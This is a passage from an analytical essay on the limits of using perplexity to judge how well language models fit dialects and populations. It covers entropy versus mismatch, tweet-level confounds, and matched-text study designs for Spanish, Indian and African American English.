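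Spanish allows a test across countries that share a language, because researchers have estimated the amount of web text from each one. *Digital Linguistic Bias in Spanish* (Kawasaki, 2026) asked language models which words people use in 21 Spanish-speaking countries, counting Puerto Rico. A car, for example, is a *coche* in Spain and often a *carro* in Latin America. The correct answers came from a database of 934 concepts for which local linguists had marked the usual words in each country.

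An earlier study by Marina Mayor-Rocher and colleagues, which used only 30 questions, found an almost perfect correlation between models' scores and the amount of digital text from each dialect area. The first version of Kawasaki's paper tested three OpenAI models and concluded that the amount of text did not explain the differences in scores. The current version tests ten models from several developers, and its results are more mixed. The amount of text generally had the stronger association with scores when models answered yes or no to one word at a time, but a country's difference in vocabulary from Spain mattered more when they chose from a list of words.

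Equatorial Guinea has the least text of the 21 countries, about 20 million tokens, and on average it came last in the yes-or-no questions. But it came third when the models chose from a list. Its vocabulary is close to Spain's, so the models could have got many of those answers right by treating it as Spain, much as a model might predict Canadian tweets well by treating them as American.

These associations are tentative because they come from only 21 countries, and the amounts of text are estimates from a separate web corpus, not counts from the models' training data. Spain has by far the most text, about 49 billion tokens, and Kawasaki measured how much each country's vocabulary differed from Spain's because the models did best there. Spain alone could therefore strongly influence both associations. The test also measures models' answers to questions about words, which may not match how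 well they predict text containing those words.

Chile looks like the best evidence that plentiful text isn't enough, but its low scores need checking against a better answer key before they count as strong evidence. It ranks fourth in amount of text, with 6.6 billion tokens, yet all ten models scored lowest on Chile when choosing from a list. Chilean vocabulary differs a lot from Spain's, which would fit Kawasaki's explanation. However, the database gives *carro* and *coche* as the usual Chilean words for a car and leaves out *auto*, the everyday word there. If there are many such errors, the models may have lost points for correct answers. Kawasaki accepts that errors in the database could contribute to differences between countries.

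## Causes of high perplexity that the measure cannot tell apart

Tweets from a city can have high perplexity because a model has learned little of the English used there, or because those tweets would be hard for any model to predict. Perplexity combines both causes in one number, and further scoring with the same model cannot separate them.

### Entropy and mismatch

Let P(x) be the probability that someone in a population writes the tweet x, and Q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected surprise at the population's tweets is the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting log P(x) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

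−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The part containing only P is the entropy of the population's writing. This is the surprise that would remain if the model's probabilities were exactly right, so better training can't reduce it. The rest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or mismatch, which is the extra surprise caused by the model's probabilities differing from the population's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree everywhere. Dividing everything by the average number of tokens in a tweet gives the equation per token.

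Suppose a model is given "I'm late because of the" and assigns "traffic" a probability of 0.6 and "rain" 0.4. In one town, half of the people who start a tweet this way write "traffic" and half write "rain". The entropy of their choice is 1 bit and the model's cross-entropy is 1.03 bits, so only 0.03 bits come from the mismatch between the model's probabilities and what people write. In a second town it never rains and everyone writes "traffic". The entropy there is zero, so the model's cross-entropy of 0.74 bits is all mismatch. The model has a worse score in the first town even though its probabilities fit that town better.

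The same reversal can happen with whole populations. The invented figures below are in nats per token.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Perplexity | 24.5 | 20.1 |
| Entropy | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Lowest perplexity any model could reach | 18.2 | 12.2 |
| Mismatch | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A has the higher perplexity, but it is only 35% above the minimum, compared with 65% for B. A researcher who sees only the top two rows would conclude that the model fits A worse. Standardising the scores wouldn't change their order.

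Estimating each population's entropy and subtracting it does not solve the problem, because reliable estimates require strong assumptions about the structure of the text, such as that each word depends only on the few words before it. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) makes this argument about text that models generate, and it also applies to tweets. The simplest estimator counts how often each text occurs. In a sample of 1,000 different tweets, each occurs once, so the estimate is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits per tweet, whether the city's people could have written thousands of different tweets or billions. A sample of 2,000 different tweets would give about 11 bits.

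Even that assumption doesn't help much with long contexts. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) proves that, for these simple models, the log-perplexity of a fixed text splits exactly into a divergence and an entropy calculated from the text's word counts. But the entropy is substantial only for very short contexts. In a small sample, almost every five-word sequence occurs just once, so the next word looks certain and the calculation assigns nearly all the log-perplexity to the divergence.

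Counting works for single words, and Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) found in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* that single-word entropy varied by 1.86 bits across eleven test sets. That difference is enough to multiply perplexity by 3.6, so they compare scores only within a test set. Their test sets range from science questions to stories, so tweets from two cities probably differ much less. But even a much smaller difference could change the order of countries in the middle of the 2024 table.

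A good model provides an upper limit on the entropy of a population's text, since that entropy can't exceed any model's cross-entropy on the same text. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used this limit to estimate the effective entropy of 10,000 texts from the Pile at about 0.71 bits per byte. But upper limits for two cities don't show which city's entropy is higher.

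Entropy cancels when two models score the same text, so any difference between their cross-entropies is a difference in mismatch. For example, Magnusson and colleagues found that a model trained on C4 got worse at predicting 65 of their domains as training went on. The test text hadn't changed, so the model's mismatch with it must have grown.

### What makes a tweet hard to predict

The invented tweets below all contain "home", one of the 250 keywords in the 2024 study, so any of them could have entered a sub-corpus.

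| Cause | Invented tweet | Likely source of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar or vocabulary | They preponed the match so I am reaching home early only | "preponed" (moved earlier) and the final "only", both Indian usages |
| Local names and events | Stuck at Silk Board again, home by ten | A road junction in Bengaluru |
| Mixed languages | Traffic na naman, I'll be home late | "na naman", Tagalog for "again" |
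| Spelling and typing | finaly home, waht a lnog day | Three misspelt words |
| Subject matter | Took the home roast past first crack and lost the acidity | Coffee-roasting terms |
| Date of writing | Asked ChatGPT for the quickest way home | A product newer than OPT and BLOOM |

Several of these causes can produce the same score. Suppose an ordinary tweet has 20 tokens and a total surprise of 80 bits, for a perplexity of 16. In one city, a place name in every tweet adds 10 bits. In another, unfamiliar grammar adds 2 bits to each of five words. Tweets from both cities then total 90 bits, for a perplexity of 22.6. The model may predict the first city's English very well except for the local place names.

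Dunn and colleagues concede that their scores don't separate knowledge of the language from knowledge of the world. Yet they conclude that the models can't generalise from the language of particular populations to language as a whole. That conclusion holds only if a substantial part of the gap is linguistic, and the study doesn't measure how large that part is.

In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested slang separately from other vocabulary. They removed Indian and Australian slang from example sentences and asked seven models to pick the missing phrase from four options. The models averaged 54% on the Indian phrases and 44% on the Australian ones, although OPT and BLOOM had fitted Australian tweets far better than Indian ones. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and the slang test had only 64 Indian phrases against 313 Australian ones. Still, it gives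 some reason to doubt that slang accounts for much of India's high perplexity.

Language mixing raises perplexity mostly through a mismatch between the text and the model's training data, because a bilingual reader in Manila would find "na naman" easy to predict. If mixing were the main cause of poor fit, BLOOM should do relatively better than OPT where people mix English with one of BLOOM's 46 languages. It does for France, but its score for India is no better than OPT's and its score for Pakistan is much worse, even though its training data includes Hindi and Urdu. This evidence isn't decisive, because South Asian tweets often put Hindi and Urdu in Roman letters, a form that may have been rare in BLOOM's training data.

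Misspellings can raise either the entropy of the text or the mismatch between the text and the model. Random typing errors add entropy that no model could remove, because nobody can predict which letters a hurried writer will swap. A model could learn a regular spelling such as "nyt" for "night", so most of the surprise that spelling causes is mismatch.

People writing in a second language make more errors, but they may also use fewer different words, which makes their text easier to predict. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured both effects together by scoring essays with a small Llama 3.2 base model.

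| Essays | Cross-entropy per token, native writers | Cross-entropy per token, non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.99 | 2.50 |
| Czech | 3.19 | 3.48 |

They attribute the reversal to the languages, saying that limited vocabulary matters more in English, while Czech has more complex word endings to get wrong. A weakness of the English comparison is that it sets 91 exam essays by Chinese students against 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who were younger and writing for a different purpose. If the effect extends to tweets, it could help explain why both models fit English tweets from China slightly better than average. Some of those tweets may use plainer English, with lower entropy, without being especially close to the training data.

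In Al Ali and colleagues' Czech data, perplexity varied more with the kind of text than with whether the writer was a native speaker. Human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40 and a general corpus of magazines, news and books averaged 3.30, a difference about three times the one between native and non-native essays. The 2024 study avoids contrasts this large by using only tweets, although the tweets' topics can still differ.

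The date a text was written overlaps with several of the other causes. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), a model's predictions of text written after its training period got worse fastest for proper nouns and numbers, including politicians' names such as "Bolsonaro" and "Pompeo". Predictions of common nouns got worse more slowly, but there were so many common nouns that they drove the overall decline. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) notes that language changes faster on social media than in printed news, and says it is hardly possible to separate the passage of time from changes of topic.

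Dunn and colleagues don't give the dates of their tweets. Every sub-corpus has at least one tweet from the pandemic or later, because "covid" is a keyword, but the rest could be older, and the mix of years could differ between cities. But their split by time period makes this a minor worry for well-sampled places. If a tweet's date strongly affected its score, the earlier and later halves of a city's samples should have differed, and in nearly all of the 153 places they did not.

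### Length, format and contamination

Perplexity can also rise or fall with how researchers prepare the text, including how long the documents are, as the short posts from Gab showed in the Paloma benchmark. Suppose a model's loss is 8 bits on each of the first five tokens of any tweet and 4 bits on each later token. A 10-token tweet then averages 6 bits per token, a perplexity of 64, while a 20-token tweet averages 5 bits, a perplexity of 32. If people in one city wrote 10-token tweets and people in another wrote 20-token tweets, the first city's perplexity would be twice as high even if the model predicted both cities' English equally well at each position.

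Whether this affects the 2024 results depends on whether the models scored each tweet on its own or all 250 in a sub-corpus joined together. Dunn and colleagues don't say which in their paper or conference slides. Scoring the tweets separately would give each sub-corpus 250 cold starts, while joining them would produce roughly 5,000 tokens, which would fill three inputs of at most 2,048 tokens each. There would then be only three cold starts, and tweet length would matter much less.

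Joining tweets before scoring them also affects comparisons between populations. After reading 50 tweets from Nairobi, a model may give "matatu" a much higher probability in the 51st. The score would then partly measure how quickly the model adapts to a place, and could understate how poorly it predicts a single tweet from there. A city full of near-identical automated posts would also seem very easy to predict, since the model could copy the pattern. Magnusson and colleagues score documents separately because they regard joined documents as a form of in-context learning, in which the model picks up information from examples in its input.

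Formatting can have a far larger effect than any population difference in the 2024 study. The model with a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of academic papers and 14 on an overlapping one was trained only on C4. Models trained on broader mixtures, which included academic papers and code, had no such spike on the first collection. The entropy of that collection must therefore be modest, and nearly all of the C4 model's high perplexity came from mismatch, mainly with the LaTeX markup. Two other models trained only on web pages also had high perplexities, 21,652 and 1,409, on code for Max, a programming language for music. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a single set of cleaning filters may have completely removed some kinds of text from these models' training data.

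Tweets contain less markup than LaTeX papers, but they still contain links, user names, hashtags and emojis. Dunn and colleagues don't describe how they treated these. The random characters in a shortened link are almost impossible to predict, so if the links were left in, a city where people share many of them would get a higher perplexity.

Contamination, the presence of test text in the training data, lowers perplexity instead. OPT's listed sources don't include Twitter, but they do include news stories and Reddit comments, which often quote tweets. If they quote American tweets most often, memorisation could explain some of the model's good fit to Americans' tweets. The effect is probably small, because most of the study's 21.5 million tweets are unlikely to have been quoted anywhere.

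### The 2024 study against Paloma's guidelines

Magnusson and colleagues set out five guidelines for evaluating models by perplexity. The 2024 study by Dunn and colleagues does not fully meet any of them, partly because the researchers used models that other people had trained.

| Guideline | What it asks for | The 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Decontamination | Remove training documents that contain test text | Not possible with released models, and the paper reports no check for overlap |
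| Training order | Train all models on the data in the same order, where possible | Not possible with released models |
| Subsampling | Choose sample sizes that make scores about equally precise for every domain | Met roughly for sub-corpora, but not for places |
| Vocabulary | Use one vocabulary for all models, or else bits per byte | Not met between OPT and BLOOM; z-scores of perplexity instead |
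| Evaluation format | Feed text to every model in one consistent way | Unstated |

Training order matters least here because, although it can make one model differ from another, it is the same for every city a given model scores. The vocabulary rule also matters mainly when comparing models, unless the tokeniser splits some populations' text more than others'.

The subsampling problem is easier to quantify. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores on C4 varied less as samples grew, so they aim for at least 100,000 tokens per domain. Roughly 20 sub-corpora would supply that many. A typical place in Oceania has over a million words, while one in Russia or Brazil has about 15,000.

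The most serious omission is the evaluation format, because a reader can't tell how much tweet length affected the results. It is also the easiest to fix, since Dunn and colleagues could publish their scoring code or add a sentence to the paper.

Following all five guidelines still wouldn't separate entropy from mismatch. They are mainly meant to make comparisons between models fair, and the entropy of the test text cancels when the models are scored on the same text. It doesn't cancel in the 2024 study, which compares populations whose texts have different entropies. Magnusson and colleagues sort their domains by the median perplexity of six models, which they treat as giving some sense of each domain's intrinsic difficulty. But Indian text would also have a high median if all six models had seen too little Indian English. The agreement between OPT and BLOOM is ambiguous for the same reason.

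### Lower perplexity, worse speech recognition

A group can also have the lower perplexity and still get much worse results from speech recognition. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The test used 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the recording's length. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

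The researchers then checked whether the Black speakers' wording was harder to predict. They couldn't inspect the language models inside the commercial products, so they used three public ones to score transcripts made by people. All three had lower perplexity on the Black speakers' transcripts.

| Language model | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 |
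| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |

Koenecke and colleagues think a difference in vocabulary at least partly explains the lower perplexity of the Black speakers' speech. The two groups spoke a similar total number of words, but the Black speakers used 5,651 different words and the white speakers 6,280. The researchers also calculated a perplexity from each group's own word frequencies, ignoring context. This is a crude but direct measure of entropy, because it requires no trained model. The result was 386 for the Black speakers and 452 for the white speakers, which is 17% higher. Under the three language models, the white speakers' perplexities were 22% to 33% higher, so lower entropy could plausibly account for much of the Black speakers' apparent advantage.

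The models were not better at African American grammar. The researchers scored five phrases with and without a form of "be", and GPT-2 had a higher perplexity every time for the African American version, which leaves it out. Perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor", and 570 for "where they from" and 20 for "where are they from". Some of these gaps would shrink or even reverse if surprise were totaled rather than averaged over tokens, because the standard version has an extra token, but the last gap is too large to reverse.

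Such phrases had little effect on the overall average because they were rare in the transcripts. The 150 recordings that a linguist annotated averaged 47 words, with 3.5 African American features of pronunciation but only 0.5 of grammar. Pronunciation mostly disappears in writing, and the researchers removed more of it by changing "aks" to "ask" and "tryna" to "trying to". This may help explain why *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* found the opposite on Twitter, where African American tweets had the worse fit. Those tweets kept their writers' spelling and came from users selected for distinctively African American wording.

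The high error rates seem to come mainly from how the speech recognisers handle sound. Koenecke and colleagues found 206 pairs of short phrases that a Black and a white speaker had said in identical words, such as "and my mother was a". Wording can't explain why errors were still about twice as common for the Black speakers.

Robertson, Penn and Dunbar reached a similar conclusion with newer, open recognisers in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024). They sorted sentences from two of the same places by how predictable the text was. The best recogniser got 38% of words wrong on the most predictable sentences from Princeville, North Carolina, but 26% on the least predictable ones from Rochester, New York. Princeville's speakers had many more African American features in their speech. Their interviews were also recorded on cassette in 2004, about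 a decade before most of the others, so some of the difference may be due to the tape.

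## Study designs that separate the causes

A study can rule out some causes of high perplexity by keeping them the same in the texts it compares. If two texts have the same meaning, for example, subject matter can't explain why one is harder to predict.

### The same meaning in two varieties

Yang used texts matched in meaning to compare the perplexity of different varieties of English under Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. A rule-based program called Multi-VALUE rewrote standard American English texts in five other varieties, and Yang divided the perplexity of each new version by that of the original. Yang also damaged the originals at random, for example by dropping letters, to provide a scale for judging the ratios. The last column of the table below gives the logarithm of the ratio.

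| Change to the standard text | Perplexity ratio | Extra surprise per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of letters dropped | 12.53 | 2.53 |
| Singapore English | 4.92 | 1.59 |
| Indian English | 3.99 | 1.38 |
| 5% of letters dropped | 3.52 | 1.26 |
| African American English | 3.13 | 1.14 |
| Appalachian English | 2.10 | 0.74 |
| Chicano English | 1.46 | 0.38 |
| Alternating capitals | 0.73 | −0.31 |

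In all five varieties, almost every rewritten text had a higher perplexity than its original. Both versions mention the same people, places and events, so unfamiliar local names can't explain the increase. A change of form alone can multiply perplexity several times.

The program's output may not match the form people in Singapore or India use. A program can apply a grammatical feature more often than speakers do, or in combinations they would avoid. The ratio of 3.99 partly measures how well the models fit the program's rules, so it can't be used to estimate the gap for real Indian tweets. Yang recommends collecting matched text from native speakers instead.

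The ratios are also per token, which can be misleading. In the last row of the table, text wRiTtEn LiKe ThIs had a lower perplexity than clean text, probably because the tokenisers cut it into many short pieces, some of them easy to predict. Under all seven tokenisers Yang tested, the Appalachian versions took the most tokens, followed by the African American, Chicano, standard, Indian and Singapore versions. The Indian and Singapore versions had the highest ratios, but those ratios are inflated because these versions had the fewest tokens.

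The difference in token count probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose a standard sentence has 20 tokens at 3 nats each, and the Indian version has 18 tokens at 4.38 nats each. The Indian version's surprise is 46% higher per token and 31% higher in total. The totals would be equal only if the Indian version had about a third fewer tokens than the standard one.

Yang also had human-written pairs for African American English. In one collection, people had rewritten African American tweets in standard English. In another, African American English speakers had rewritten standard reasoning questions in their own variety.

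| Collection | Ratio for African American English | Ratio for 15% of letters dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-generated texts | 3.13 | 12.53 |
| Tweets | 2.89 | 9.64 |
| Reasoning questions | 1.65 | 2.06 |

African American English had the higher perplexity in all three collections, so the result doesn't depend on the program's rules. But the size of the difference varies a lot, as does the effect of dropping letters, so ratios from different collections aren't comparable.

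Yang then tested whether the tokeniser was responsible, by forcing nine instruction-trained models to read the reasoning questions one character at a time. The measure here was the model's uncertainty, meaning how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens, rather than its surprise at the actual one. With either way of splitting the text, the models were more uncertain on the African American version in 93% of pairs. The gap in task accuracy didn't close either. (The paper's introduction describes the gap in uncertainty as narrower under character splitting, while its results describe the change as inconsistent.)

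This makes it unlikely that splitting words into awkward pieces at reading time causes the whole gap. The tokeniser could still contribute, because all nine models had learned from text split by their usual tokenisers. Yang also ran the test only on African American English, so a tokeniser might matter more for Indian or Singapore English, where the token counts differ in the other direction.

Yang also tested what base models would learn from each version. Training on a text slightly changes a model's parameters, and Yang measured how closely the changes from two texts pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. The average was 0.35 for matched questions in standard and African American English, 0.36 for standard questions paired with copies missing 15% of their letters, and 0.57 for unrelated standard questions. Yang infers that dialect is harder for the models to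 learn from, but the result shows only that the two versions would change a model in different ways. The unrelated questions may also share a lot of formatting, which would raise their similarity.

Even an ideal model would have a small gap on matched text, because it has to predict the first words without evidence of which variety the writer is using. Suppose 1% of all text is in African American English, the rest is in standard English, and the model has learned the exact probabilities of both. It would give an African American English text at least 1% of the probability that a perfect model of that variety alone would give, so the text's total surprisal would be higher by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Over a 20-token tweet, that is up to 0.33 bits per token, which would raise perplexity by up to 26%. Most of this increase should come in the first few words, so scoring only the second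 half of a text, with the first half as context, would largely remove it.

### The same context before both continuations

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests models on the second half of tweets. The researchers took 17,479 tweets from TwitterAAE, had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into standard English, and split both versions into a context and a continuation. They used six instruction-trained models with 14 to 70 billion parameters to score all four pairings of context and continuation.

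All six models had lower perplexity on the standard continuation, whether the context was standard or African American. When the context was "But I ain't doing no dishes", for instance, five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Even when each continuation followed a matching context, the African American continuations had 2.4 to 5.1 times the perplexity of the standard ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity was 67.7 on the African American continuations and 15.5 on the standard ones.

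The researchers conclude that the models fail to adapt to African American English. But a model can adapt and still have lower perplexity on the standard continuation, as in this invented example.

| Context | Standard continuation (nats per token) | African American continuation (nats per token) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| African American | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

The African American context lowers the surprise of the African American continuation by 0.6 nats and raises the surprise of the standard continuation by 0.4. The gap falls from 1.6 to 0.6 nats, so the model has adapted, although the standard continuation is still easier to predict. The change in the gap measures adaptation better than the gap itself because each continuation appears in both rows, so anything that makes it hard to predict after either context, such as a rare name, cancels out.

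Machine translation is a more serious problem. People wrote the African American tweets, while a language model wrote the standard versions, and text from language models tends to be easy for other language models to predict. The translation also tidied up spelling and capitals. One of the paper's examples begins "My Fone Kno Me So Well" and capitalizes almost every word. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between a person's casual typing and a machine's clean prose. Gemini also translated each standard version back into African American English, and the researchers used these back-translations to check the translations and to test sentiment labels. Scoring the back-translations as continuations would provide a partial control, because both versions would be machine-written.

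Where the tweets are cut also matters, so the researchers checked cuts at the midpoint and at random points near it, and calculated a summary score for each. The score adds the standard continuation's advantage in log-probability after a standard context to its advantage after an African American one. It stayed positive for every model, and the researchers take this as confirmation that the standard continuation is more probable even after an African American context. A positive sum doesn't show that, because an advantage of 50 after standard contexts and a disadvantage of 10 after African American ones would also produce one.

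The position of the cut had a large effect when the researchers asked the models to choose the better continuation. After African American contexts, Phi-4 chose the African American continuation 40% of the time with the original cuts and 60% with midpoint cuts. The researchers attribute the change to missing or repeated words where a context meets a continuation from the other version. Gemma 3 chose the African American continuation 63% of the time even with the original cuts, although its perplexities favoured the standard one. A model's perplexity on a phrase therefore does not reliably predict whether it will choose that phrase when asked.

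For all six models, the summary score was highest for tweets with clause-level features, such as the double negative in "ain't nobody". It was also positive for every other kind of grammatical feature compared.

### A noise baseline

If a model treated dialect as badly typed standard language, dialect and random errors should be about equally hard to predict. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, while studying stereotypes about dialect speakers. They had GPT-4o translate 350 Wikipedia articles from seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German, into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

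Bui and colleagues made a noisy version of the standard text by altering each word with a probability of 50%. Half of the alterations changed, removed or added a letter, and the other half did the same with a whole word. The dialect articles had significantly lower perplexity than this noisy text, so Bui and colleagues infer that the models are familiar with the dialects.

This is a weak test, because the result depends on the amount of noise. They chose 50% because 25% noise gave token counts too far from those of the dialect text, not because 50% is a natural standard of difficulty. In Yang's results, African American, Indian and Singapore English all had lower ratios than text with 15% of its letters missing, but only African American English had a lower ratio than text with 5% missing.

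A model could learn some of a dialect's regular spellings and grammar within a single article, even if it had never seen the dialect before, but random errors stay unpredictable however much of the text it has read. A fairer baseline would alter each word the same way every time it occurs, so that the model could learn those changes too. The models may also have already seen the dialect articles, since Wikipedia is a common source of training data.

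### Earlier tests with hidden words

Researchers tried similar designs on older models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. In a cloze test, everyone completes the same sentences, so differences in context can't affect the result. *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Sheng Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used cloze answers from people who had reported their age, gender, race and education. The models' predictions were furthest from the answers of young, non-white men. Some of the gaps between groups were smaller in larger models, except among BERT models.

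A cloze test can also estimate entropy, which is hard to do for whole tweets. If 100 people from one group fill the same gap, a researcher can count how often each word comes up and see directly how varied the answers are. But the participants don't choose the topic or the sentence structure, so the test misses most of their own language.

Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) hid phrases in 346 pairs of matched African American and standard English texts for *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*. The African American texts came from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and four speakers of the variety wrote the standard versions. GPT-3, BART and T5 generally had higher perplexity on the hidden phrase in the African American version. The gap was largest for verb phrases, where African American English has forms that standard English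 lacks, such as "gone" for the future in "I'm gone do it later". These phrase-level scores point to grammar more directly than a score for the whole text does. However, the collection is small, and the density of African American features varied widely between its sources.

Tests with hidden words also showed the difference between comparing two groups' text and comparing two versions of one text. Salutari, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Bias of Transformer-Based Language Models for African American English*, started with unmatched transcripts: 63,814 utterances from interviews with African Americans in Washington, DC, and 25,113 from everyday conversations among other Americans. They hid each word in turn and recorded the correct word's rank in the model's predictions. Their error score is 1 minus the reciprocal of that rank, so it is 0 for first place, 0.5 for second and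 0.9 for tenth.

They then took 150 of the African American utterances and standardised only double negatives, contractions such as "I'm'a", and uses of "be" that differ from standard English. The table gives the average error for three of their seven models. Its last two columns cover the 50 utterances that involved "be".

| Model | All African American utterances | All standard utterances | "Be" utterances, original | "Be" utterances, standardised |
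|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 0.497 | 0.441 | 0.589 | 0.408 |
| RoBERTa | 0.536 | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.458 |
| BART | 0.613 | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.556 |

On the full transcripts, BERT did better on standard English, while RoBERTa and BART did better on African American English. On the matched utterances, all seven models did better on the standardised version, for all three kinds of feature. Koenecke and colleagues had similarly found lower perplexity for Black speakers overall but higher perplexity for their distinctive grammar.

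Salutari and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa and BART were trained on less standard English in the web pages that Reddit users shared. That may be right, but interviews and everyday conversations differ in many other ways, and the unmatched comparison can't separate their effects. The matched comparison gives much clearer evidence about grammar, but changing "where you going" to "where you are going" adds an easy word, which lowers the average error even if the other words are no easier. In an eight-word utterance, one perfectly predicted extra word would reduce RoBERTa's error from 0.609 to 0.541, almost half of the drop in the table. Some of the edits replaced a word instead of adding one, so added words probably explain less of the drop than this.

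### Subtracting the score of a local model

Researchers can't ask the people who wrote 21.5 million tweets to rewrite them in standard English, so geographic studies need other designs. One is to train a second model on text from the place being studied and use its perplexity as a baseline. As of December 2026, no geographic study of perplexity appears to have done this.

Let H be the entropy of a population's writing, D(Q) the mismatch of a general model Q, and D(L) the mismatch of a local model L. If both models score the same new text from that population, the expected difference between their cross-entropies is:

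[H + D(Q)] − [H + D(L)] = D(Q) − D(L)

The entropy cancels, but the local model's mismatch remains, so the answer is exact only if the local model is perfect. The next table applies this comparison to the two invented populations from the previous section, where A had the higher perplexity but B had the larger mismatch. All figures are in nats per token.

| | A | B, with plenty of local text | B, with little local text |
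|---|---|---|---|
| General model's cross-entropy | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Local model's cross-entropy | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.95 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| General model's true mismatch | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local model's own mismatch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The differences rank A and B correctly if the local models are good. But when there is little text from B, its local model is poor, and the general model seems to fit B almost perfectly. This error would tend to hide bad fit in the places with the least text. For example, the samples from a typical Russian or Brazilian place in the 2024 study are far too small to train a language model from scratch.

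A better approach is to train the general model further on each place's tweets, using the same amount of text everywhere, and then score tweets it hasn't seen. The improvement is a lower limit on the general model's mismatch, because D(L), the mismatch that remains after the further training, can't be negative. A large improvement is therefore good evidence of poor fit. A small one could mean that the general model already fitted the place well or that it learned little from the extra text. Using equal amounts of text doesn't fully solve this, since a place with more varied English would need more text to reach the same accuracy.

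A model that had seen few tweets would probably improve with further training on any tweets. To remove that effect, a researcher could train one copy of the model on tweets from Chennai and another on tweets from Chicago, then score new Chennai tweets with both. The Chennai copy's advantage would come from what is particular to Chennai, including its street names, politicians and automated weather posts as well as its English.

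### Separating names from other words

Masking names would help distinguish unfamiliar English from unfamiliar places. The simplest method is to keep the names in the text but exclude their tokens from the average. If a 20-token tweet has 90 bits of surprise and a two-token place name accounts for 18 of them, excluding the name lowers the average from 4.5 bits per token to 4 and the perplexity from 22.6 to 16.

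Leaving names out of the perplexity calculation removes their own contribution but not their effect on the words that follow. A model that hasn't learned that Silk Board is a road junction may also assign low probability to later words about traffic. Replacing the name with a well-known one, such as Times Square, would reduce that effect, but the result may be a tweet that nobody would write. Both methods depend on finding the names, and a program trained on American news could miss more of them in tweets from Chennai than in tweets from Chicago. No geographic study of perplexity appears to have tried this.

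Measuring surprise separately for each word type can show differences that a single score hides. Salutari and colleagues did this for their two sets of transcripts. Of the word types they examined, the gaps between the two groups were largest for particles such as "up" and "out", pronouns, and prepositions. All seven models had lower average errors on pronouns for the African American speakers, even though BERT did worse on their speech overall.

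For tweets from two cities, the breakdown can also show whether one city uses more of the hard kinds of word or whether the same kinds are harder there. Let f be the share of tokens that belong to a type and s the average surprise of that type. The gap between cities A and B then splits exactly into two sums over the types:

gap = Σ (f_B − f_A) × (s_A + s_B)/2 + Σ (s_B − s_A) × (f_A + f_B)/2

The left-hand sum is the part due to a different mix of words, and the right-hand sum is the part due to different surprise within each type. Here is an invented example, in bits.

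| Word type | Share of tokens, A and B | Average surprise, A and B | Gap from the mix | Gap from surprise within the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical words | 50%, 45% | 2.0, 2.4 | −0.11 | 0.19 |
| Other ordinary words | 40%, 40% | 5.0, 5.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Names | 10%, 15% | 8.0, 8.0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| All | 100%, 100% | 3.80, 4.48 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

City B's average is 0.68 bits higher. About 43% of that difference comes from the mix of words, mainly because City B's tweets contain more names. The rest comes from ordinary and grammatical words being harder to predict there. This pattern in a real study would be much better evidence that the model fits the local English poorly than a high score alone.

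The result depends on accurate part-of-speech labels. Deas and colleagues note that standard taggers do worse on African American English, partly because forms like habitual "be" have no equivalent in standard English. Salutari and colleagues checked 100 words per part of speech by hand in each variety and found that the labels were correct for all the pronouns but only 92% of the particles. Any geographic study would need a similar check in each region.

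Grammatical words could still be harder to predict in city B because people there build their sentences in more varied ways, which would raise the entropy. To help settle this, researchers could train the general model further on the city's tweets and subtract this local model's score from the general model's score within each word type. If the further training made grammatical words much easier to predict, the general model had been missing patterns that it could have learned.

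## From fit to representation

Even if a study proved that a model fits the English of Chennai worse than the English of Chicago, that would not show whether the model represents people in Chennai worse, or works worse for them. Dunn and colleagues treat fit, representation and performance as nearly the same thing. Their title refers to how well models "represent" populations, and they conclude that many populations "will be inequitably treated" unless developers adapt the models to them.

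### The argument step by step

Their reasoning relies on five claims:

1. An adequate general model of English would predict comparable samples equally well, wherever people wrote them.
2. The study's samples are comparable.
3. The models do not predict the samples equally well.
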